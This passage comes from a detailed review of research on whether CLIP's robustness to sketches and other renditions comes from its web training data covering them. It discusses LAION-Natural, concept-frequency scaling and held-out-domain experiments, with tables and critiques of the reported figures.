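Natural images in a rendition test can inflate a model's score, since a model that has learned only from photographs may get them right. The paper counts ImageNet-R among the test sets with considerable contamination, because the classifiers at their default thresholds label almost 10% of it as natural. The figure is 2.2% according to the hand labels. ImageNet-R includes origami, toys and embroidery, which are real objects with real texture, and the classifiers may be labeling photographs of them as natural when a person would hesitate to do so. According to the hand labels, DomainNet's infographics and paintings are more contaminated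 than ImageNet-R.

DomainNet-Real has the reverse problem, since 11% of its images are renditions. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) took their domains from DomainNet's labels instead of training a style classifier. This avoids classifier errors, but they added DomainNet-Real images to the training data for their "natural-only" condition, which probably brought in some renditions. They describe the base data in that condition as mostly natural, which is a weaker requirement than 98% precision.

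Cleaning removes far more than the contamination. All 1,000 Quickdraw images in the hand-labelled sample are renditions, but the cleaned version keeps only about a third of the Quickdraw test set because the classifier's confidence was too low on the rest. About 93% of ImageNet-Val is natural, and the cleaned version keeps 36%. The remaining images are those the classifier scores as most typical of their domain, and they could be easier or harder to recognise than the ones removed. A change in accuracy between the original and cleaned test sets therefore can't be attributed only to removing contaminating images.

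### Leakage into LAION-Natural

For the coverage question, the most important property of the classifiers is how many renditions they leave in LAION-Natural. If 5% of its images were misclassified, as on the held-out test, 2.8 million of them would not be clearly natural.

The real number is probably lower, because about half of LAION-200M is natural, judging by the hand labels, compared with only a third of the test images. This leaves proportionally fewer other images to select by mistake. With 95% precision and 44% recall, the classifier correctly selected about 440 natural images in the test and wrongly selected about 23 of the 2,000 others, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would wrongly select around 1.2 million of the roughly 100 million images in LAION-200M that are not natural, which is 2% of LAION-Natural.

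Many of the 1.2 million images wrongly included in LAION-Natural are likely to be ambiguous, such as a photograph of a tattooed arm, because these are harder to tell from natural images than a pencil sketch is. The published precision figures don't separate ambiguous images from clear renditions. If a tenth of the 1.2 million were clear renditions, LAION-Natural would contain 120,000 of them. That is many more than the 5,000 to 15,000 that the classifiers find in ImageNet, but a smaller share of the dataset (0.2% compared with 0.4% to 1.2%). LAION-Natural is therefore about as free of drawings as ImageNet by share, though it may contain more of them. Any drawings left in the dataset would help a model recognise sketches, which would make coverage look less important than it is.

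A difference in subject matter could instead make the lack of drawings seem more important than it is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't balance the kinds of object in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, and they expect the two datasets to differ in this respect. If the classifier rejects most images of some class, a model trained on LAION-Natural will recognise few sketches of that class, partly because it has seen few images of the class of any kind.

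The cleaned test sets suggest that this does happen. ImageNet-Val has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. If the classifier had kept a random 36% of them, every class would almost certainly have kept some images, but 15 classes disappeared completely. ImageNet-V2, with ten images per class, lost 74 classes, where chance alone would remove about 12. The paper doesn't list the missing classes, but ImageNet includes comic books and crossword puzzles, which a filter for natural texture would tend to reject. Fifteen classes is a small share of the total, and CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural do about as well on photographs as models trained on the same number of random LAION images, so the filter can't have removed too much of what they need to recognise everyday objects.

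## Training CLIP on photographs alone

A CLIP model trained only on LAION-Natural has learned from tens of millions of web photographs and almost no drawings. Its accuracy on sketches and paintings therefore measures how well it generalizes from one domain to another. The 2023 pruning experiment couldn't measure this because it left most of the drawings in the training data. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a series of photograph-only models and compared them with models trained on unsorted web images.

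### Natural images against a random sample

They again used ViT-B/32 and trained it from scratch on all 57 million images in LAION-Natural, and on random subsets of 45, 30, 16 and 4 million. For each model, they trained a second one on an equally large random subset of LAION-200M. Every model went through its training set 32 times, so the models in each pair differ in the kind of images they trained on but not in the amount of training.

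For a test set $T$ and $n$ training images, they then divided one accuracy by the other:

$$R_n(T) = \frac{\text{accuracy on } T \text{ after training on } n \text{ natural images}}{\text{accuracy on } T \text{ after training on } n \text{ random LAION images}}.$$

They call this ratio the relative corrected OOD accuracy, where OOD stands for "out of domain". A ratio of 1 on sketches would mean that a model loses nothing by training on photographs alone. Photographic test sets are in domain, so the ratio on them serves as a control. If LAION-Natural were just a worse dataset, with poorer captions or fewer kinds of object, models trained on it would do badly on photographs too.

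On the cleaned test sets, the ratio is about 1 or higher for natural images and about 0.4 for most of the rendition sets, and it hardly changes between 4 million and 57 million training images.

The table gives average accuracy (%) for the largest models, all trained on 57 million images. To make LAION-Mix-13M, the researchers replaced 13 million images in LAION-Natural with images from LAION-Rendition. For LAION-Mix-16M, they replaced 16 million. The natural columns average five test sets (ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet-Real), and the rendition columns average seven (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the other five DomainNet domains).

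| Training set | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned | Natural, standard | Renditions, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 | 36.88 | 21.98 |
| Random subset of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 | 37.62 | 40.66 |
| LAION-Mix-13M | 38.97 | 40.78 | 37.28 | 40.48 |
| LAION-Mix-16M | 38.58 | 42.07 | 36.92 | 41.46 |

CLIP trained without renditions recognises 17.81% of the cleaned renditions, less than half as many as CLIP trained on a random sample. It does slightly better than the random-sample model on photographs.

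The mixed datasets make the result much more convincing. Unlike LAION-Natural, a random sample of LAION contains tens of millions of ambiguous images, such as collages and pages of text, as well as drawings, and any of these ambiguous images might have helped. LAION-Mix-13M has hardly any of them. It shares about 44 million images with LAION-Natural, and its other 13 million are clear renditions. Substituting these renditions for natural images raises accuracy on renditions from 17.81% to 40.78% and lowers accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point.

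LAION-Mix-13M needs 23% renditions to match a random sample in which the classifiers find only 8% to 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that ambiguous images in the random sample explain the difference, because they expect those that combine photographic and drawn elements to help, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers undercount renditions. The annotator labelled 26% of a random LAION sample as renditions. At that rate, 57 million random images would include about 15 million renditions, close to the 13 million in the mixture.

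### Why the standard tests show a smaller loss

On the standard test sets, the LAION-Natural model scores 21.98% on renditions and the random-sample model scores 40.66%, a ratio of 0.54. The ratio on the cleaned sets is 0.45. It is higher on the standard sets partly because their renditions include some photographs. When cleaning removes these, the LAION-Natural model loses about 4 points and the random-sample model about 1.

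The stray photographs probably don't account for the whole 4 points, though. By the hand labels, an average of 5% of the images in the seven rendition sets are natural and another 6% are ambiguous. If the LAION-Natural model recognised 40% of all these, as it does in the natural tests, they would raise its score by about 2.5 points. The rest may arise because the strict cleaning also removed many real renditions. These are likely to be paintings and shaded drawings that keep some texture, which a model trained on photographs should recognise more easily than flat cartoons. The loss on renditions in general is therefore somewhat smaller than the cleaned sets show and larger than the standard sets show, but it is around half by either measure.

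The comparison on the cleaned photographs may instead favor the LAION-Natural model, because the same classifier selected those photographs and the model's training data. The training and test images may therefore share whatever features the classifier relies on, which could explain why the model is almost 3 points ahead. On the standard photographs, it is 0.7 points behind. The cautious conclusion is that removing renditions makes no real difference to performance on photographs, even though the LAION-Natural model trained on far more photographs than the model it is compared with.

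### One advantage disappears and another stays

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also plotted effective robustness, because a ratio between two CLIP models doesn't show how either compares with the older, ImageNet-trained networks. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet subsets of various sizes to draw the baseline, and plotted the CLIP models on the same graph, with ImageNet-Val accuracy on the x-axis.

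They first checked whether the few drawings in ImageNet distort this baseline. They filtered ImageNet with the natural-image classifier at a looser setting (90% precision), which left about a million images, and trained more ResNets on these. The new networks performed no differently from ones trained on the same number of unfiltered ImageNet images, so an ImageNet network's modest ability to recognise sketches seems to come from photographs.

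On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural have the lowest effective robustness of the CLIP models compared, and they lie much closer to the ImageNet baseline than those trained on LAION-Rendition. Models trained on LAION-Mix-13M lie close to those trained on ordinary LAION. The paper concludes that single-domain models perform similarly to ImageNet-trained ones. It gives no figure for the remaining advantage, but training on photographs alone removes most of CLIP's well-known lead on these two test sets.

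This result is close to what the coverage explanation predicted. Under the generalization explanation, 57 million photographs should have produced far more robustness than ImageNet's 1.28 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues link the failure to shortcuts such as reliance on texture. In a collection of finely textured images, texture remains a useful cue no matter how many images the collection contains.

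The other plot, which averages ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, shows a very different pattern. All the CLIP models trained on parts of LAION have about the same effective robustness on these photographs, whether or not their training data includes renditions. Renditions therefore don't explain why CLIP loses less accuracy than an ImageNet network on a photograph of, say, a chair lying on its side.

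Mayilvahanan and colleagues say this is because their filter keeps the natural images, which matter most for natural test sets. That explanation fits LAION-Natural and the mixtures, but it fits LAION-Rendition less well. Models trained on LAION-Rendition saw almost entirely drawings, paintings and graphics, yet they also show little change in effective robustness on photographs. This may be partly due to how effective robustness is measured, which Shi and colleagues had already criticised. A model trained on drawings does poorly on ImageNet-Val, so the baseline predicts low accuracy on ObjectNet as well.

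Having renditions in the training data therefore explains most of CLIP's advantage on renditions, but none of its advantage on unusual photographs. The second advantage might still come from similar images in the training data, since web photographs include many badly framed snapshots that ImageNet lacks. Testing this would require defining such snapshots, removing them from the training data and retraining CLIP.

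Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same contrast in DomainNet, where changing the training data affected the CLIP models' results a lot on the five rendition domains but barely on DomainNet-Real. These results can't be compared directly with the ImageNet baseline, because the ResNets were tested on a reduced version without classes such as the Great Wall of China, while CLIP had to choose among all 345 classes.

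### Why removing close matches had cost so little

In the pruning experiment, CLIP lost 12% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and 7% on ImageNet-R after the researchers removed the close matches to all six test sets from its training data. When trained on natural images alone, CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on most rendition sets. These results can both be right because the two experiments removed very different images.

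The pruned dataset still had about 12 million clear renditions (6.4% of its images), compared with perhaps 120,000 in LAION-Natural. Since 13 million were enough for LAION-Mix-13M to match a random sample, the pruned model's high score is no longer surprising. The 2023 paper had credited CLIP's performance to some other property of the training data, which for renditions turns out to be mostly that the data contains more of them.

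This argument doesn't yet show that renditions less similar to the test images are enough to restore accuracy, because the renditions in LAION-Mix-13M include close matches that the pruned dataset excludes. A direct test would add to LAION-Natural only the renditions that pass the 2023 similarity limits and measure whether accuracy recovers. The small losses from pruning strongly suggest that it would.

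### How much of an illusion

In the paper's abstract, Mayilvahanan and colleagues claim that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". They state the claim more mildly elsewhere. In a workshop abstract from earlier in 2024, they wrote that large-scale data "merely obscures the issue". On their project page, they say that images of the same kind in the training set "significantly influenced" CLIP's performance. In the body of the paper, they write that CLIP "does slightly generalize but much less than previously assumed".

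The last wording fits the numbers best, although even "slightly" may be too strong. Guessing would score at most about 0.3% on the rendition tests, since most have 345 classes and ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000. A model that scores 17.81% after training on photographs has therefore transferred a good deal to drawings. ImageNet-trained networks also transfer to sketches, so nobody should have doubted that some transfer exists. "Illusion" is a fair word for the belief that web-scale training had made this transfer much better, but not for everything CLIP can do with a drawing after learning from photographs.

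The 17.81% figure may be too high, because LAION-Natural still contains some drawings. The classifier misses some, and others are included because road signs with a human figure count as natural under the labelling handbook. ImageNet's renditions made no measurable difference to the ResNets, which suggests that a small number has little effect, but LAION-Natural could contain ten times as many as ImageNet. One could test whether they matter by tightening the classifier's threshold further and checking whether accuracy on renditions falls at equal dataset size.

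Any shortage of object classes in LAION-Natural would shift the figure in the opposite direction, but probably not by much. The standard photographic tests include DomainNet-Real, which has the same 345 categories as the DomainNet rendition sets, and the LAION-Natural model scores less than a point below the random-sample model on the natural average. A few classes could be badly affected without changing that average much, but it is hard to see how they could produce a 22-point gap on renditions.

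### Would a bigger model close the gap?

All the CLIP models in the experiment are ViT-B/32, and the largest training set has 57 million images, a seventh of what OpenAI used in 2021. Mayilvahanan and colleagues see no sign that their results would fail at larger scales. They point out that the ratio stayed at about 0.4 while the data grew fourteenfold, and that earlier work found effective robustness to depend on the composition of the data and not on its size.

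These two arguments imply different results as training data grows. On the cleaned renditions, the photograph-only model's accuracy of 18% and the random-sample model's 40% are 1.1 apart on the logit scale. If the two kinds of model stay on separate trend lines that are parallel on that scale, this distance will stay the same, but the ratio of the first accuracy to the second will change. With the random-sample model at 20%, the ratio would be 0.38. If more data raised that model to 80%, the photograph-only model would reach 57%, and the ratio would be 0.71. We would therefore expect the ratio to look constant at the sizes tested even if it rises later. Much larger collections of photographs could greatly improve a model's accuracy on drawings, though a model trained on both photographs and drawings would remain more accurate.

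On architecture and loss function, the reply relies mainly on Fang and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same data have similar effective robustness whatever their design. This evidence is indirect, because the training data in those comparisons were not strictly limited to one domain. Kempf and colleagues add some support from much smaller experiments. They varied how many visual domains CLIP trained on, first with a ResNet-50 as the image network, and found that more domains made it more robust. The trend held when they switched to transformer-based image networks, though they tested only clipart and sketches to save computing time. It also held when they replaced their base data with two larger caption datasets, CC3M and CC12M.

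Nobody appears to have repeated the photograph-only training from scratch with a larger model or disputed its figures. The training doesn't require a prohibitive amount of compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to train about 28 CLIP models, or under 300 hours each. They also announced the release of the datasets and trained models.

Later work mostly takes the result as given. Teterwak and colleagues cite it as evidence that domain contamination has a substantial effect. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also accept it in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*. Because they considered retraining CLIP too expensive, they tried to make an already trained ViT-B/32 forget a domain.

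The method attaches a small classifier to the image network and trains it to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise. At the same time, it trains the image network to make the classifier fail, which pushes the network to represent DomainNet images as if they were noise. The network also continues to train on 595,000 ordinary captioned images so that it keeps its other abilities. The table gives accuracy (%) before and after this training, with a control trained only on the captioned images.

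| Test set | Original CLIP | Captioned images only | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet-Sketch | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet-Clipart | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet-Real | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |

This procedure is a poor substitute for retraining. It lowers accuracy by 12 points on DomainNet's sketches and 7 points on its photographs, but by less than 2 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which also consists of sketches. The procedure seems to have damaged CLIP's handling of DomainNet in particular more than its knowledge of drawings, so the results neither confirm nor weaken the findings from LAION-Natural.

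Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. It did worse on datasets that differed more from ImageNet, a result they describe as consistent with domain contamination. But their measure of difference combines images with class names, and the image part alone had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.10). The measure also uses distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's original web training data, so it can't show what that data covered.

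*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark study of action recognition in video, provides some evidence on larger models. It tested three CLIP models, up to ViT-L/14, and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model that takes images and text, without training any of them on the task. They did very well when the visual style changed. On first-person videos of kitchen work, however, the best model reached 39.71%, against 59.78% for a standard method trained on such videos from other kitchens. The study attributes the good results to web-scale pretraining covering those changes of style well. The results fit that explanation, but nobody controlled what these models had trained on, and telling apart fine hand movements in a kitchen may be harder than recognising an action in a cartoon.

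## How accuracy rises with the amount of test-domain data

CLIP trained only on photographs recognises fewer than half as many renditions as CLIP trained on ordinary web images, and replacing 13 million of its 57 million photographs with renditions closes the gap. Accuracy with other amounts of renditions also matters, because a model that can recognise drawings after training on a few thousand of them has learned something different from one that needs ten million.

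### Changing the ratio of renditions to natural images

In a 2024 experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch, varying the share of training images that came from LAION-Rendition while keeping the total number fixed. They repeated this for several totals. They then plotted each model's average accuracy on natural images against its average accuracy on renditions, and treated the mixture furthest from the origin as the best.

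At every size, the best model had trained on both kinds of image, but the paper gives two conflicting ranges for the best ratio of renditions to natural images. In the text, it is between 1:3 and 1:1, so a quarter to half of the images are renditions. In the plot's caption, it is between 1:1 and 3:1, or half to three quarters. The version published at ICLR in 2025 still contains both ranges. Each is the inverse of the other, so the researchers probably reversed the order of the ratio in one of them.

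The accuracies they give for two mixtures of 57 million images don't establish which range is right. Increasing the number of renditions from 13 million (a rendition-to-natural ratio of 1:3.4) to 16 million (1:2.6) raised accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests by 1.3 points and lowered it on the cleaned natural tests by 0.4. If these small differences aren't noise, adding renditions was still helping overall at 1:2.6, which is consistent with both ranges. LAION-Rendition has only 16 million images, so the researchers couldn't add more renditions at this size, and they could have tested a 3:1 mixture only with totals of up to 21 million.

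By the hand labels, LAION has about one rendition for every 1.9 natural images, which is within the range in the text but well below the one in the caption. If the text is right, an ordinary web crawl may already be close to the best mixture. If the caption is right, it may have far too few renditions. Either range is best only if photographs and renditions are equally important. Someone who mostly needs to classify photographs would do better with fewer renditions than either range suggests.

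### Adding renditions to a fixed number of natural images

When the total number of images is fixed, every added rendition replaces a natural image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they added more and more renditions to a fixed set of natural images. They repeated this with natural sets of different sizes.

Per image, adding renditions raised accuracy on renditions much more than adding natural images did. A model trained on relatively few renditions classified new renditions more accurately than one trained on far more natural images. Adding renditions also improved accuracy on natural images, but the gains were small and shrank quickly as more were added.

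The number of natural images still mattered, because models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take this to mean that natural images teach the model some features that are also useful for renditions. Natural images were still less useful than renditions, as one would expect if photographs teach a model that dogs have muzzles and four legs while drawings teach it how a few lines can represent a muzzle.

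The saving in renditions could come entirely from a head start in accuracy. Suppose that every tenfold increase in renditions adds 15 points of accuracy, whatever else is in the training set. A model that starts 7.5 points ahead because of its extra photographs would then need about a third as many renditions to reach any given accuracy, even though adding renditions helps it no more than it helps a model without those photographs. To show that photographs make renditions more useful for training, one would have to find that accuracy rises more steeply with added renditions when the training set has more photographs.

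The shared features could also be textual. Every natural image comes with a caption, so a larger natural set gives CLIP's text network more examples of class names. Each model also goes through its training set 32 times, so a larger set means more training steps. Training all the models for the same number of steps would rule out this last explanation.

### Counting how often a concept appears

These experiments count renditions regardless of subject, so a drawing of a teapot counts as much as a drawing of a dog. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted by subject and ignored style. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names and nouns from captions. For example, the caption "A man is wearing a hat" yields "man" and "hat".

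They then counted the training examples of each concept in three steps:

1. A program reduces the words of every training caption to their dictionary forms and builds an index, so that it can look up all captions containing a concept. For a concept of several words, it keeps the captions that contain all of them.
2. RAM++, an image-tagging network, checks which concepts each training image shows. GPT-4 wrote a short description of every concept to help it with synonyms and related terms.
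3. The concept's frequency is the number of image–caption pairs found by both searches.

Both searches are necessary because captions often don't describe their images. The image and caption shared no concept in 36% of YFCC-15M pairs and 5% of LAION-400M pairs. A manual check of 200 pairs from each dataset gave similar figures (40.5% and 7%).

### The log-linear relation

Udandarao and colleagues compared these frequencies with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models on 17 classification datasets. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency $f$:

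$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f.$$

Here $b$ is the number of points that each tenfold increase in frequency adds. The same pattern appeared in image retrieval, with different prompt sentences, with counts from captions or images alone, and with two modified versions of CLIP's training method. In some models, accuracy dipped for the most frequent concepts. The researchers suggest that many of these are ambiguous words, such as "watch" and "bear", or broad ones, such as "dog".

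The table shows accuracy (%) by the number of matching training pairs for four models with the same image network, ViT-B/16. CC-3M and CC-12M are datasets of about 3 million and 12 million captioned web images.

| Training set | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.27 | 11.98 | 17.21 | 27.48 | 39.24 |
| CC-12M | 16.48 | 25.59 | 32.07 | 45.65 | 57.06 |
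| YFCC-15M | 20.75 | 25.06 | 29.68 | 38.73 | 45.96 |
| LAION-400M | 51.77 | 52.09 | 57.12 | 61.32 | 70.73 |

Between the second column and the last, each tenfold increase in examples of a concept adds about 10.5 points for CC-12M and 6.2 for LAION-400M. At those rates, gaining 10 points requires about 9 times as many examples in CC-12M and about 41 times as many in LAION-400M. "Exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this relationship.

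Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's performance "does not constitute 'zero-shot' generalization". This is true in the older, stricter sense of "zero-shot", which Radford and colleagues had said they weren't using.

The table also has a pattern that the log-linear trend doesn't explain. The LAION model scores 52% on concepts with one to ten matching pairs, twice the CC-12M model's score, and does just as well on concepts with none. CLIP may recognise these concepts partly by using what it learned from other concepts, or the counts may be too low. The researchers set the image tagger to avoid false matches, even though this meant missing real ones, and they left concepts with a count of zero out of their main plots because the counts are noisy.

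The comparison is also between different concepts, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data and retrained the model. Rare concepts may be harder for reasons other than rarity. Many are bird species or aircraft variants that differ from one another in small details, and they would probably be hard to classify even with plenty of examples.

### Controls and a test of rare concepts

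Frequent concepts also tend to have more training images that closely resemble the test images. To find out whether that explains the trend, Udandarao and colleagues deleted the 50 million images most similar to the test images from LAION-200M, using Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 2023 near-pruning method. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million was much less accurate, but its accuracy still rose log-linearly with concept frequency.

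The main text describes the deleted images as the ones most similar to the test sets, but according to the appendix, they were chosen for similarity to ImageNet-Val only. The control may therefore have left in close matches to the other 18 classification and retrieval datasets. The result still agrees with the finding that near-copies explain little of CLIP's performance.

The trend also appeared in another control, which used SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated images and captions with a deliberately different distribution of concepts. This control helps separate the effect of a model's own training data from that of a concept's general popularity, which is hard to do with the web datasets alone because concept frequencies are strongly correlated across them (0.63 to 0.97).

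The researchers also built a test set of rare concepts, *Let It Wag!*, with about 130,000 images of 290 concepts that were among the least frequent in LAION-400M, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They downloaded only images dated after January 2023, to reduce overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on this set than on ImageNet. The paper describes the drop as up to 20 points, but its results include larger drops, such as that of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which scores 63.3% on ImageNet and 33.5% on the rare concepts.

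Larger models trained on newer data narrow the gap. The largest one trained on WebLI, a closed dataset, scores 83.4% and 67.3%. Rarity probably explains only part of the gap, since telling two warblers apart is harder than most of what ImageNet requires. A fairer comparison would match rare and common concepts for difficulty, for instance by training a separate classifier on equal numbers of images of each.

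### Why a smooth curve fits both memorising and transfer

A smooth rise in accuracy with the number of test-domain examples is good evidence that coverage matters, especially when researchers have varied that number themselves. It doesn't show whether the model stores the examples and recognises only test images that resemble them, or learns features that also apply to very different images.

Even a model that could do nothing but memorise would produce a log-linear curve under plausible conditions. Suppose that images of a concept come in $K$ varieties, that variety $k$ turns up with probability $p_k$, and that the model classifies a test image correctly only if it has trained on that variety. After $n$ training images, its expected accuracy is

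$$A(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\left[1-(1-p_k)^n\right].$$

If a few varieties are common and most are rare, with $p_k$ proportional to $1/k$, then $A(n)$ is almost exactly linear in $\log n$ over most of its range. With a million varieties, each tenfold increase in training images adds about 16 percentage points. The model assumes no transfer between varieties.

In one experiment, Udandarao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to make portraits of 360 public figures, and six volunteers judged whether the results matched a reference photo. Accuracy again rose log-linearly with how often the person's name appeared in the training captions. A model can infer little about a face from a name, so it must have learned each face largely from pictures of that person. Accuracy therefore follows the same kind of curve when a model has to memorise as when it could in principle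 generalise.

### Predicting accuracy on new combinations of objects

Testing a model on combinations that were missing from its training data is more informative, because memorised scenes help less. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with ordinary photographs in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. From two retrieval tests, in which CLIP finds the image for a caption or the caption for an image, they selected examples whose objects all appeared in the training data but never all together.

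To predict whether CLIP would succeed on an example $x$ with objects $o_1, \dots, o_n$, they used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

$$f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}.$$

Using the geometric mean assumes that CLIP recognises each object separately, so its chance of getting two objects right is the product of its chances for each. If one object appears a million times and another a hundred times, the geometric mean is 10,000. The ordinary average would be about 500,000, which would hide how rare the second object is.

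The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies predicted success on new combinations in every model Wiedemer and colleagues tested. CLIP retrieved images about as well for new combinations as for familiar ones, and it retrieved captions only slightly worse for new combinations. The researchers conclude that CLIP learns objects independently and can recombine them, and they describe underrepresented objects as the bottleneck. In their formula, doubling an object's frequency helps equally whether the object is common or rare, but it takes a million more images for an object that has a million and a hundred more for one that has a hundred.

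This is evidence against the view that CLIP merely stores whole scenes, but several details weaken it. The counts use Udandarao and colleagues' method, which counts an object only if it appears in both the image and the caption. A photograph of a dog on a skateboard captioned "my dog" would not count as a combination of the two. Wiedemer and colleagues found that 89% to 98% of the examples in the caption search were new combinations, compared with 17% to 44% in the image search. They attribute the difference to background objects that captions mention inconsistently. Many of the supposedly new combinations have probably appeared in training images. A scene of four objects also counts as new even if the model has trained on any three of them together.

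The scoring is also lenient. In the main results, CLIP succeeds if the right answer is among its top ten, so when a caption mentions a man and a giraffe, it may succeed by recognizing only the giraffe.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested only combinations of objects, because their method can't reliably detect styles. They expect similar results for other simple combinations, such as an object's shape with an unusual texture, but not necessarily for scenes where a model must track which attribute belongs to which object. If class and style combined in the same way, CLIP's accuracy on sketches of dogs would depend on how often it had trained on dogs and how often on sketches, even if its training data contained no sketches of dogs.

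## Generalizing to a domain or combination that was held out

Kempf and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on controlled mixtures of domains to test whether class and style combine as readily as objects do. They also tested a seemingly harder case, in which the model trains on photographs, paintings and clipart but no sketches. Their mixtures lie between ordinary web data, which include every common style, and LAION-Natural, which contains almost only photographs.

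Training from scratch matters here because many tests of domain generalization leave out a domain only when fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model. Son and colleagues argue that such tests may overestimate CLIP's robustness, since its web training data may already include the domain.

### Four training mixtures

The base data were ImageNet-Captions and the photographs from DomainNet-Real, which together cover all 345 DomainNet classes. The other styles came from DomainNet's five remaining domains. Kempf and colleagues set aside 15 classes for testing: aircraft carrier, axe, banana, barn, bed, candle, lion, mountain, necklace, penguin, pizza, saxophone, television, tractor and traffic light. They drew these at random from the 147 DomainNet classes with an exact counterpart in ImageNet, took at most one from each broad category, and rejected a few that were too similar to classes already picked.

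With sketches as the test domain, the four mixtures were:

1. natural images only
2. natural images, clipart, infographics, paintings and quickdraws of all classes, but no sketches
3. natural images of all classes, and sketches of the 330 classes outside the test
4. natural images and the four other domains for all classes, and sketches of the 330 classes outside the test.

Every model had therefore trained on photographs of lions but not on DomainNet's sketches of them. At test time, each model had to name sketches of the 15 classes, choosing among all 345 class names. The researchers also trained reference models whose training data included sketches of the 15 classes, to see how well models would do with direct exposure to them.

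They repeated the procedure with each of the five domains as the test domain and trained each model three times. For each test domain, they kept the training sets roughly equal in size, although the natural-only set was slightly smaller. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the 15 classes.

| Training data | Clipart | Infograph | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
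| All domains except the test domain | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Natural images, and the test domain for 330 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| All domains, but the test domain for only 330 classes | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| All domains and all classes (reference) | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

### How much the other domains help

Training on clipart, paintings, infographics and quickdraws raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the training data contained no sketches. This transfer to a held-out domain is far larger than the variation between runs, and it closes about 43% of the gap between the natural-only model and the reference model. When clipart is held out instead, the figure is 44%.

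The result doesn't extend to all five domains. Infographics gained less than 2 points and paintings gained nothing. Paintings often have about as much detail as photographs, so training on photographs may already have given the model most of what transfers. Including paintings in the training data still added about 8 points on paintings, a gain that no combination of other domains produced.

Kempf and colleagues also added the domains one at a time. When sketches were the test domain, clipart and paintings helped most, while infographics and quickdraws added little or slightly reduced accuracy. When clipart was the test domain, sketches helped most. The order could affect these results, because a domain added late has less left to contribute. Still, it is not surprising that clipart and sketches help each other, since both show objects by their outlines and leave out most of the texture.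 A sketch of a lion is therefore not entirely new to a model trained on lion clipart, even if sketches count as an "unseen domain", and some of the transfer could come from training on a similar style.

The natural-only model recognised 44% as many sketches as the reference model, very close to the 45% for renditions in the LAION experiment, where the photograph-only CLIP had trained on 57 million images. The close match is partly luck, because a second reference model, trained on natural images and sketches of all classes without the other domains, reached 50.3% accuracy and would lower the ratio to 39%. It probably did better because the total number of training images was fixed, so leaving out the other domains made room for more sketches. Still, in both experiments, the model trained only on photographs lost more than half of the accuracy that direct coverage gives.

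### Why seeing part of a domain can hurt

Adding sketches of 330 classes to the natural images didn't help CLIP recognise sketches of the other 15. Accuracy was 19.2% with them and 19.5% without. When the training data also included the other domains, accuracy was 28.1% with the partial set of sketches and 30.1% with none. The 0.3-point difference is well within the spread between runs. The 2-point difference is larger than that spread, but on clipart and paintings the partial set made no real difference when the other domains were included. The table is therefore stronger evidence that partial coverage doesn't help than that it hurts. The lack of help is still surprising, because a model trained on tens of thousands of sketches should have learned how pencil lines depict things.

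Kempf and colleagues suspected that models learn a shortcut. Every sketch in the training data belongs to one of 330 classes, so a model can learn to assign any sketch to one of those classes. This rule is wrong for every test image, because the test sketches all belong to other classes.

CLIP's loss function makes the rule easy to learn. Suppose a training batch contains a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a lion. The loss pushes the sketch's embedding towards its own caption and away from all the others, including the lion's. Other sketches of dogs offset this effect for dog captions, but no sketch is ever pulled towards a lion caption. Over many batches, the model therefore learns to treat the look of a sketch as evidence against "lion", a bias that a model never trained on sketches does not have.

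To test the explanation, the researchers replaced DomainNet's sketches with ImageNet-Sketch sketches from classes that are not among the 345 possible answers. A model can learn the style from these sketches without learning to favour any of the answers. The next table compares accuracy (%) on the same 15 classes.

| Sketches in the training data | Natural images as the rest | All other domains as the rest |
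|---|---|---|
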